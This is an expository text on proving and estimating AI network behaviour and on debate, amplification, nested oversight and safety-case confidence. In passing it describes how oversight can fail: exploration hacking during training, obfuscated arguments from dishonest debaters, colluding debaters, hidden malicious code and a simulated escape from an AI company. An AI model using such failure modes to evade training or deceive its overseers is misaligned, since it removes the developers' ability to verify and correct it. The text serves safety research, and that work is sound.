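The verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues describe would have to prove something about the AI system itself, which is usually a neural network. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long except for tiny networks. At the other extreme, anyone can prove that a network's accuracy is at least 0% without looking at the network. A compact proof is a compromise that takes much less work to check than running every input but still guarantees a useful level of performance.

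To build a piece-by-piece proof, researchers replace each part of the network with a simpler description and bound the difference between the two. The descriptions come from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what algorithm a trained network carries out. The differences are like the per-step errors in earlier sections, except that each comes from a part of the network instead of a step in time.

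### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very simple transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each one reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Its single attention head scores each number, turns the scores into weights and uses these to blend information about the four numbers. The researchers trained 151 such networks from different random seeds, and on average the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences.

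All the networks learned the same method. Larger numbers get higher scores, so each number receives about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes the network's weights and computes a lower bound on its accuracy, and the argument shows that this bound holds for any weights. A mistaken idea of how the network works can therefore make the bound weak but not false. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic needed to run its program. They compared 102 proof strategies, including the four in this table.

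| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with two parts of the network approximated more cheaply | about 2 million | 28.3% |

Running every sequence takes about 17 million runs for sequences of four numbers and would take about 10¹⁸ for sequences of ten. The cubic strategy avoids running them all because a network of this kind gets a sequence right whenever it gets certain simpler sequences right. These contain only the largest number, the last number and one of the others, so the number of cases is proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. The proof is about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy.

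The sub-cubic strategies consider only two numbers at a time. They count a sequence as correct only if every smaller number is far enough below the largest, which in one network excluded about 6.9% of sequences. They also have to bound parts of the network separately, which loses much more accuracy. The strategy in the last row is no shorter in practice, because the researchers found no way to handle the part that copies the chosen number with less computation. But it shows how quickly a guarantee weakens when a proof avoids multiplying out the network's matrices.

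### How the leftovers combine

Bounding two parts of a network separately loses accuracy when both depend on the same input. Suppose one part adds k to a score and another subtracts k, where k depends on the input and lies between −10 and 10. The total is always zero, but a proof that bounds each part separately must allow for −10 from both, or −20 in total, although no input produces both values. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking worst cases. Without that step, the sub-cubic strategy would have proved 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

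Other leftovers are harder to bound. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Nearly all of that product follows one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, in which a number's score depends only on the number's size. A short proof removes the main patterns from each matrix and then bounds the effect of multiplying the four leftovers together. The next table gives the results for one network as the largest difference the leftover can make between two scores.

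| Method | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 |
| Multiply them in two groups and bound the product (best version) | 5.67 |
| Bound the product row by row without multiplying | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four remainders | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by one adds about 7 to its score. The true leftover is about a quarter of that, so it does little harm. A bound of 97 is equivalent to a difference of 14 between numbers, so the proof has to allow for the network giving more weight to a number 14 below the largest. Only about 37% of sequences have every smaller number at least 15 below the largest. Further losses elsewhere reduce the proved accuracy for this network to 29%.

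The bounds grow because they assume that the remainders reinforce each other. The four matrices can stretch a vector by at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4 times, which multiplies to about 30, but their actual product stretches no vector by more than 7.6 times. To reach 30, each matrix would have to send its output in exactly the direction that the next one stretches most. The assumption makes the bound about 4 times too large over three joins between matrices, or about 1.6 times per join. At that rate, a hundred joins would inflate the bound by a factor of about 10²⁰. This is the same exponential growth as in the Lipschitz bound, but over layers instead of time steps.

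Gross and colleagues call the four remainders "structureless" because their entries look like random noise and seem to have no description shorter than the entries themselves. A prover must either compute their combined effect in full or assume the worst case. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't compound.

### Networks that combine permutations

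Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, applied the method to a different task. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another gives a third. The networks receive two rearrangements and have to name the result. Each has one hidden layer, so there are few places for leftovers to combine. The proof has four steps:

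1. Build an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its score for the right answer beats every other score.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs of rearrangements for which the margin is larger than this difference.

The idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs alike, so the second step needs only one run. Checking the whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

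Across 100 trained networks, the average proved accuracy was 50.4%, but about half had a bound close to 100% and most of the others had a bound of 0%. The idealised margin is the same for every pair, so a leftover that exceeds it tends to make the guarantee fail for all pairs at once. On inspection, 55 networks fitted the explanation, and their average bound was 91.7%. An older explanation of the same kind of network proved an accuracy of 0% in every case, because the bound on the leftovers was always larger than the idealised networks' positive margin.

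Wu and colleagues point out that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound is only weak evidence against it, because the prover may have been too pessimistic somewhere. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise presents compact proofs as a way to test explanations that researchers found by other means, which is a more modest use than proving a system safe.

### Why proofs are hard to scale up

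In a 2025 podcast episode with Daniel Filan, *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said that nearly all the work in these proofs goes into the error terms. Checking that an idealised network gives the right answer takes very little work, but showing that the real network stays close to it takes a lot. He compared this to explaining how a person grows. A complete explanation would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could stop growth, some of which are lethal in tiny doses.

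Filan asked why a prover shouldn't just multiply out the matrices. Gross agreed that this would be practical, even for large networks, if they contained only matrices. But most networks have non-linear steps between the matrices, and these may respond differently to each input. Working out the leftovers in full can then take as much work as running the network on every input.

Gross suggested changing the networks. Further training could suppress noise that does nothing, but some noise is a side effect of parts that are useful elsewhere. For example, a network may store many concepts as random directions in a space with many dimensions. Such directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the concepts barely interfere, but a prover has to compare every pair to confirm this. If the directions followed a systematic arrangement, one argument could cover all the pairs.

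He saw no fundamental barrier to proofs about large networks if developers were willing to make such changes, perhaps for very high-stakes uses. But he did not expect compact proofs about the models that companies actually deploy. He thought a prover could at most run the model on its inputs and skip a few that were almost identical to others.

### Worst cases and random signs

Suppose 100 errors add up, each of size 0.01. If they all have the same sign, the total size is 1. If each sign is independently positive or negative with equal probability, most of the errors cancel. The variances add up to 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so the typical size of the total is √0.01 = 0.1. In general, n errors of size ε can add up to nε in the worst case, but with independent random signs they typically add up to only about √n · ε. For 10,000 errors of size 0.01, the worst-case total is 100 and the typical total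 is about 1.

An error allowance that will be exceeded only rarely must be larger than the typical total error. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have independent random signs, the chance that their total falls outside ±0.54 is at most one in a million. An allowance of 0.54 is over five times the typical total of 0.1, but only about half the worst case of 1.

The networks that Gross's team studied seem to benefit from this kind of cancellation. One group of networks learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, partly by approximating the area under a curve with a row of boxes. Some boxes are too large and others too small, and the errors mostly cancel. Gross told Filan that his team didn't understand why. Their proof could not take the cancellation into account, so its bounds were poor.

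Filan suggested computing a random sample of the entries in the leftover instead of all of them. Gross thought this was promising but had not worked out the details. A sample can show that most entries are small, but it may miss a rare large one. If one entry in a 64-by-64 matrix were dangerously large, a random sample of 50 entries would miss it 98.8% of the time.

### Estimating without a proof of independence

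The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to use the smaller, random-sign figure without first proving that the errors are independent. Its paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Filan (2023), interviewing co-author Mark Xu, describes the aim as formalising this kind of heuristic reasoning. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong. It gives a best estimate, which can change when someone adds a new consideration.

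ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this could matter for catastrophes. Suppose an AI system's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately would take about three million. As with redundant safeguards, a shared cause could raise the true probability of catastrophe to as much as one in a million.

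In 2025 ARC set a more specific goal, which is an algorithm that takes a network and an explanation of its structure and estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same time. The explanation may be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to read. The algorithm must also derive its estimate from the structure rather than extrapolate from examples. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs and there is no explanation of why, the algorithm may not assume that the network outputs 1 on other inputs.

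ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives a layer-by-layer approximation method for networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear step and whose weights are random, as they are before training. The algorithm carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network. It starts from a normal distribution and tracks the most important departures from it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the computation.

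It did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as N test runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. N random test runs would have only about a 1% chance of producing such an event at all.

The guarantee applies to sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, and the algorithm scales worse with depth than random testing does. ARC lists the case where depth grows in proportion to width as an open problem. Training makes the task harder because it can make particular complicated departures from the normal distribution important, and the algorithm would then need advice about which ones to track. ARC suspects this can work but has not yet shown it.

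### When training makes errors line up

Assuming that errors have random signs is reasonable when the weights are random, but training changes the weights together and can leave errors that reinforce each other. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this when they replaced the entries of their four remainders with random draws. With the random entries, the largest difference between two scores averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The trained network's value was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher.

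The random estimate was still far closer to the truth than the best provable bound, 5.67. The researchers also had a harmless explanation for the errors. These were greatest for large numbers, and when the largest number in a sequence is high, the others tend to be further below it, so a little noise matters less. Training reduces errors that cause wrong answers on the training data but does little to remove others, so an error that matters only in rare situations could also survive.

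Even a slight tendency to line up matters when there are many errors. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical total is

ε√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

For large n, this is close to nε√ρ, which grows in proportion to n, as the worst case does. The table uses ε = 0.01.

| Number of errors | Worst case | Independent signs | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
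| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 between errors would be hard to notice with 100 errors, but with a million it makes the typical total a hundred times larger than it would be if the errors were independent.

ARC argues that a correlation too strong to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure, which a good explanation would identify. For example, a simple argument might predict that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, when it actually does so 49% of the time. The difference may arise because two parts of the circuit use the same inputs. An explanation that includes this lets the estimation algorithm correct its estimate. Developers also have to find the explanation, and ARC conjectures that a second algorithm, working alongside training, could do so in roughly the time that training takes. If the second algorithm missed an important correlation, the estimate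 of the risk could be far too low, whereas an incomplete explanation in a compact proof only weakens the guarantee.

Training against the estimate could also create such correlations. ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Like planning inside a world model, this would select for errors in the estimate as well as for real safety. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even when a model is trained against it.

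## When an argument is checked one subclaim at a time

The proofs and estimates in the previous section start from a network's weights, while debate and iterated amplification start from what an AI system produces, such as a research report or a change to a large program. When that work is too complex for a person to judge as a whole, these two methods split it into parts that a person can judge.

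In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one system has written a large change to a program and the other acts as its critic. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes a step that calls a library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live program uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up a version number.

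In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly, and its copies help with harder questions in the next round.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of s logic gates can settle a question, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. But this bound counts only the judge's reading. The debaters still have to find the step that matters, and the original theory of debate assumed they always could because they had unlimited computing power.

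### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Debaters defending a wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault.

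Their example from formal logic shows how to build one. Suppose F is false. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, "A implies F" is false. If A is false, "A implies F" is true. So exactly one of the claims is false, but someone who is unsure about A can't tell which.

The debater can split any claim X again by picking another uncertain statement B and claiming "B implies X" and "(B implies X) implies X". Both new claims are true if X is true, and exactly one is false if X is false. If the original claim is false, splitting every claim for seven rounds produces 128 claims, exactly one of which is false.

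If an argument has n steps and one flaw at an unknown place, each step is correct with probability 1 − 1/n, and checking one step at random finds the flaw with probability 1/n. With n = 100, a careful judge should be 99% confident in every step, yet the conclusion is certainly unsupported. This is consistent with the union bound, because a 1% chance of error in each of 100 steps adds up to 100%. The table shows how much the arrangement of the errors matters.

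| Errors in 100 steps, each 99% likely to be correct | Chance that all 100 are correct |
|---|---|
| Exactly one step is wrong, at an unknown place | 0% |
| Each step may be wrong independently | 37% |
| One shared cause makes every step wrong or none | 99% |

Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge. Suppose a 100-step argument is equally likely to have no flaw or exactly one. If the judge checks a random step and finds it correct, the chance that the argument has no flaw rises from 50% to 50.3%. If the judge checks 50 different steps and finds them all correct, the chance is still only 67%.

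The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. In the physics debates, two partial trees for honest answers had around 30 claims each when less than half filled in. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

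Another example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody could find at the time. A dishonest debater claims that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove with a quick test that factors exist, but can't say which claim is false without knowing which side of X a factor is on. Here the judge might notice that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof that the test works, a clue the judge didn't have in the physics arguments.

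Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support only arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless they have many flaws. They believed that many important decisions lack such an argument. A reader proposed that both debaters first write out their complete arguments, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write out.

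Amplification has the same problem. A person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer. Barnes pointed out that the resulting tree of questions can look just like a sound one unless someone expands the whole tree.

### Prover-estimator debate

In ordinary debate, an honest critic who can't name the faulty step loses. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described a protocol that lets the critic express uncertainty instead. The prover, Alice, defends an answer and the estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities. The revised version works as follows:

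1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob agrees with her.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. She also states whether Bob's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she named its direction correctly, and loses it if she named the wrong one. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
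5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose the claim is true and Bob gives it only 20%. If his probabilities for the subclaims then imply 90% for the claim, and Alice had called his estimate too low, she gains on average 0.7 times the stake for that round. If he stays consistent by giving low probabilities to true subclaims, Alice can follow the error down to the human judge. The stakes grow each round, so catching Bob late makes up for all her earlier losses.

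Now suppose that Alice is lying and one of her 100 subclaims is false. Bob can state that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each subclaim then has a 99% probability of being true, which is consistent with a probability of zero for the main claim. Alice may pick any subclaim and call 99% too low, but she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob hasn't found the false subclaim.

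### What stability requires

The protocol can reward an honest Alice only if small changes in Bob's probabilities do not change the verdict. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε, the conclusion comes out wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε, however the errors depend on each other.

If a conclusion needs all n of its subclaims, ρ is n, and the condition is the union bound. A majority vote can be far more stable. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 of the 99 supported it, one mistake would be enough, and ρ would be 50.

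If each level of subclaims can multiply an error by ρ, an error of ε at the bottom of d levels can become ρ^d·ε at the top. L has the same role in a world model's rollout. Three levels of the stable majority vote multiply an error by at most about 64. Splitting a hundred-step proof into pairs does not make it stable, because ρ is 2 at each split, so seven levels can multiply the error by up to 128.

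Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if Alice can answer all her subclaims correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. They also proved that if she answers some share of questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times her share of right answers, so lying lowers her reward. If training brings both players close enough to their best strategies, Alice is wrong on fewer than a share 5ε of questions, provided each of the two conditions on her arguments fails on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, she is wrong less than 5% of the time, but each condition may fail on only about four questions in 100,000.

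If Alice has only unstable arguments, Bob can defeat her even when she is right. The protocol then does not return the true answer, but it does not accept a false one either, so instability makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train him. It constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The bound on his size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a hundred. In the discussion below the 2025 post, Irving added that Bob must have much the same knowledge as Alice. A much stronger Alice could steer the debate into arguments that he can't defend against.

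### Has the underlying problem gone away?

Barnes praised the mathematics in the same discussion, but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The original difficulty was accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and many of those are chains in which every step must hold, which the stability condition excludes. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, suggested that the work should still significantly change the views of most people who knew of the problem, but Irving agreed with Barnes.

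Barnes saw two possible ways around this problem. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. The people in her experiments might have done better by giving more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a protocol might provide a way to tell when debaters understand a subject well enough to find any flaw, as mathematicians would in the proof of a test for prime numbers.

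Independent evidence does produce stability. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a construction that combines many independent pieces of evidence by majority vote, an old error-correction method from John von Neumann. The argument then depends on showing that the pieces are independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell even for three pieces.

Li, Xun and colleagues have since made the boundary exact in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). In their protocol, Alice states which subclaims are true, and she loses at once if ρ for her argument exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities computed from how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when most do not, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so picking one of them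 at random finds a false claim at least a quarter of the time.

Over d levels, a single debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 293 debates, each using at most one human judgement, catch it at least 99% of the time. Checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements (99³). Unlike the earlier theorem, this one holds for every individual question, and Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

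Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the checker learns the truth only by asking the human judge and the claims at the bottom are all different. For a hundred-step chain in which every step must hold, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 98 judgements. This supports Barnes's objection for such chains. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's own ability to solve problems, which is close to Barnes's second hope.

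### A safety case that rests on debate

Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind. Their research agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time, doing work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends out a report, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The sketch supports each of its four main claims in a different way.

The subclaim that the agent plays close to its best requires a proof that efficient players exist and evidence that training has produced one. The main threat is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule it out.

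To argue that good play means few errors, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, M, that develops every possible argument and counterargument and puts every path to a judge. M would take far too much computation to run. The case would show that debate gives the same answers as a slightly altered M, and that a slightly altered M is nearly always right. For an altered M to be right, branching debate must be a good way to find the truth, the judges' answers must be accurate, and small alterations must not change the outcome (the stability condition). Buhl and colleagues suggest theoretical arguments for the structure of debate and trial debates to test the judges, but they do not yet know how to support the stability condition.

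To keep the error rate from drifting, the developers go on training the agent while it works. Every answer and action goes to debate, and they retrain the agent after every k steps. Let c be the most that one decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate that remains in debate. The total loss compared with an agent that makes no such errors is then at most of order

ck√T + cε′T

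The first term comes from the delay before retraining. It grows more slowly than T, so the average loss it adds per decision shrinks. The average loss from the second term does not shrink, because training cannot remove errors that the debate fails to penalise. If we leave out constants and set c = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.001, the terms after a million decisions are 100,000 and 1,000. The delay adds more loss than the second term until the ten-billionth decision, so until then a developer gains more from faster retraining than from better debates.

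The final subclaim is that sabotage would take Z bad actions, more than the agent can take in one run. Buhl and colleagues would support this by calculating the expected number of bad actions, which is weak evidence if errors cluster in certain runs. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.001, so the average is 10 bad actions per run, and sabotage takes 50. If errors are independent, 50 in one run is practically impossible. But an agent that takes exactly 50 in a fifth of its runs and none in the rest has the same average. Because the sketch allows for remaining errors as harmful as a scheming system could make them, it also needs a limit on errors in a single run.

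Several other assumptions remain open. Random mistakes by judges should average out in training, but systematic ones do not, and the agent could learn to exploit them. Developers would also replace most human judgements with a model that simulates them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference between human and AI judges that gives developers reason to test this model separately. Some truths, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising, may have no step-by-step argument. A debater might also use one word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one branch would miss this.

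The case also needs low stakes, so that a few errors can't cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The proof it was meant to rely on has since needed a correction. The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the repaired version appeared about a year later.

### When each system vouches for the next

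In iterated amplification, each model learns from a team made up of a person and copies of the previous model, so it can inherit their mistakes and add its own. How fast the error grows depends on how the team combines its answers. Suppose each new model copies its team wrongly on one question in 1,000, and the person splits every question into three parts. If the answer is right only when all three parts are, the error rate can triple in each round before the new 0.1% is added. The upper bound on the error rate is then 12.1% after five rounds and exceeds 100% after seven.

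If the three parts are instead separate attempts at the same question, the person can take a majority vote. If the errors are independent, two of the three answers are so rarely wrong that the error rate stays near 0.1% in every round. But copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. If all three copies make the same mistakes, voting removes none of them, and the error rate grows by 0.1 percentage points a round, to 0.5% after five. Critics who expect errors to multiply and defenders who expect the team to correct them are therefore making different assumptions about whether the errors are independent.

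Developers might also use a trusted model to oversee a somewhat stronger one, then trust that one to oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each step as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They rate skill in Elo points, the scale used in chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead wins ten games in eleven. If the overseen system leads by g points in the game, the overseer wins with probability

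1/(1 + 10^(g/400))

All the steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Adding steps creates more chances to fail, but it also narrows the ability gap between overseer and system at each step. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point adds one point of skill in the game for either player. The table shows the chance that every step succeeds, depending on how much the game favours the overseer when both players are equally able.

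| Overseer's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% | 31% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% | 88% |

Intermediate overseers only make matters worse when there is no advantage. If the advantage is large, two or three steps help a little, but ten steps are worse than one.

Engels and colleagues measured how skill rises with general ability in four games between language models. In debate, where the overseer is the judge, more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters. In a game where the attacker hides a malicious function in a program, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. They estimate that, with a 400-point gap in general ability, nested oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% with the hidden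 functions and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The rates fall further for stronger systems.

The percentages come from old models in simplified games. The debate result also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, whereas capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. But the formula counts any lost game as final, although people might discover the failure later and start again from the last system they trust. If they couldn't, a 99% chance of success over five steps would require each overseer to win 99.8% of the time, which takes a lead of about 1,080 points in the game over a system more capable than itself.

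## How much confidence survives in a structured safety case

Nested oversight succeeds only if every overseer wins, and the debate safety case holds only if nearly all of its twenty-odd claims are true. Safety engineers have several rules for calculating confidence in such an argument's conclusion from confidence in its parts. For the same three subclaims, these rules can give a confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the subclaims relate to each other.

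### Claims, side claims and evidence

A structured safety case is a tree with the main claim at the top. Each claim rests on subclaims, and the branches end in evidence such as test results. A step may also need a side claim stating the conditions under which it is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a software example. Testers show that their tests exercised the program to a required level, and engineers conclude that the program contains no unreachable code. The side claim is that the testers measured that level on the code the machine runs, not on the source code. If the side claim is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, however thorough the tests were.

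In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, assessors check the logic before they calculate anything. The subclaims and the side claim must together entail the claim above them. Assessors also look for defeaters, which are reasons why a step might be wrong, and either remove each one or accept it as a negligible remaining doubt. They then estimate their confidence, meaning their own probability that a claim is true. If they are 80% confident in a subclaim and 90% in its side claim, and the inference keeps 95% of that confidence, their confidence in the claim above is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%.

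### Seven components of a cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues applied an earlier version of this method to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Nobody can test whether an AI system would help with types of attack that don't exist yet, so the case relies on monitoring after release. The fragment claims that the developers will detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

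- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day;
- the developers update the safety case within five days of detection;
- they take the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

Each of the three subclaims has its own evidence and side claim, and one more side claim connects the subclaims to the conclusion, which makes seven components. The table shows the figures Barrett and colleagues chose for illustration.

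| Part of the argument | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Connection to the conclusion | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Barrett and colleagues combined their confidence in the seven claims in two ways. The first was to sum the doubts, which applies the union bound to claims. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the guaranteed confidence is 0. The second was to multiply the confidences, which gives 0.17, rounded to 0.2 in their paper.

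For an overall confidence of 95%, the doubts about the seven components can total at most 0.05. That is about 0.007 each, which gives the figure of 99.3%. Multiplying the confidences instead of summing the doubts gives almost the same requirement. With 100 components, each would need 99.95%. If each had only 99.3%, overall confidence would be 30% by summing the doubts and about 50% by multiplying the confidences. For an overall confidence of 99.9%, each of the 100 components would need 99.999%.

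The sum of doubts is a union bound, so it is valid even when the claims depend on one another, although Barrett and colleagues state that it assumes independence. This matters for the fragment because the people who monitor attacks, revise the case and shut down the system may share a budget and a team. Such links can make the product of the confidences wrong, but subtracting the sum of doubts from 1 still gives a valid lower limit on confidence.

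Both rules estimate the chance that every component holds, but the conclusion can be true even when one doesn't. If monitoring took two days to notice an attack but the revision took only three, the developers could still remove the system within a week. A low figure therefore means that the argument gives the conclusion little support, not that the system is dangerous.

A developer can sometimes gain confidence by claiming less. Being 99.3% sure that monitoring will catch every new attack within a day is harder than being sure that it will catch at least 90% of them in that time. But the weaker claim allows some failures, and these can add up across stages. If each of the three stages works at least 90% of the time, the union bound guarantees only that all three work at least 70% of the time, so the developer has more confidence in a weaker conclusion.

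The figures can also help developers decide what to investigate. Barrett and colleagues supposed that settling a doubt about detection would raise the evidence figure for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and that settling a doubt about removal would raise the figure for removal from 0.8 to 0.9. The product rises from 0.17 to 0.25 in the first case and to 0.20 in the second, so the detection doubt is worth more effort if both take equally long to settle. This comparison is useful even if nobody trusts the absolute numbers.

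### Why a claim has several subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both rules but no longer recommend either for general use. Both make confidence fall at each level of the tree, largely regardless of the argument's content. Adding a second, independent reason to believe a claim therefore lowers the calculated confidence in it. In their new method, the rule depends on why the claim has several subclaims. The table applies the old and new rules to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

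| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All required, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All required, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal weights | average of the three | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | weighted average | 0.865 |
| Contained | the highest of the three | 0.9 |
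| Diverse | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

Cumulative subclaims build on each other, so assessors judge each one assuming that the earlier ones are true. In the example, confidence in the second subclaim is 0.85 on its own but 0.89 if the first is true, and confidence in the third rises from 0.8 to 0.95 if the first two are true. Multiplying confidence in the first subclaim by these two conditional figures gives exactly the probability that all three are true.

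The cyber fragment is of this kind, because the developers can revise the safety case within five days of detecting an attack only if they detect it, and they remove the system in response to the revision. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the wording of the subclaims already makes them conditional, so multiplying is correct here. They get 21.8% because they leave out the side claim that connects the subclaims to the conclusion. Including it gives 17% again. The result is exact only if whoever supplied the figures for revision and removal assumed the earlier stages had succeeded.

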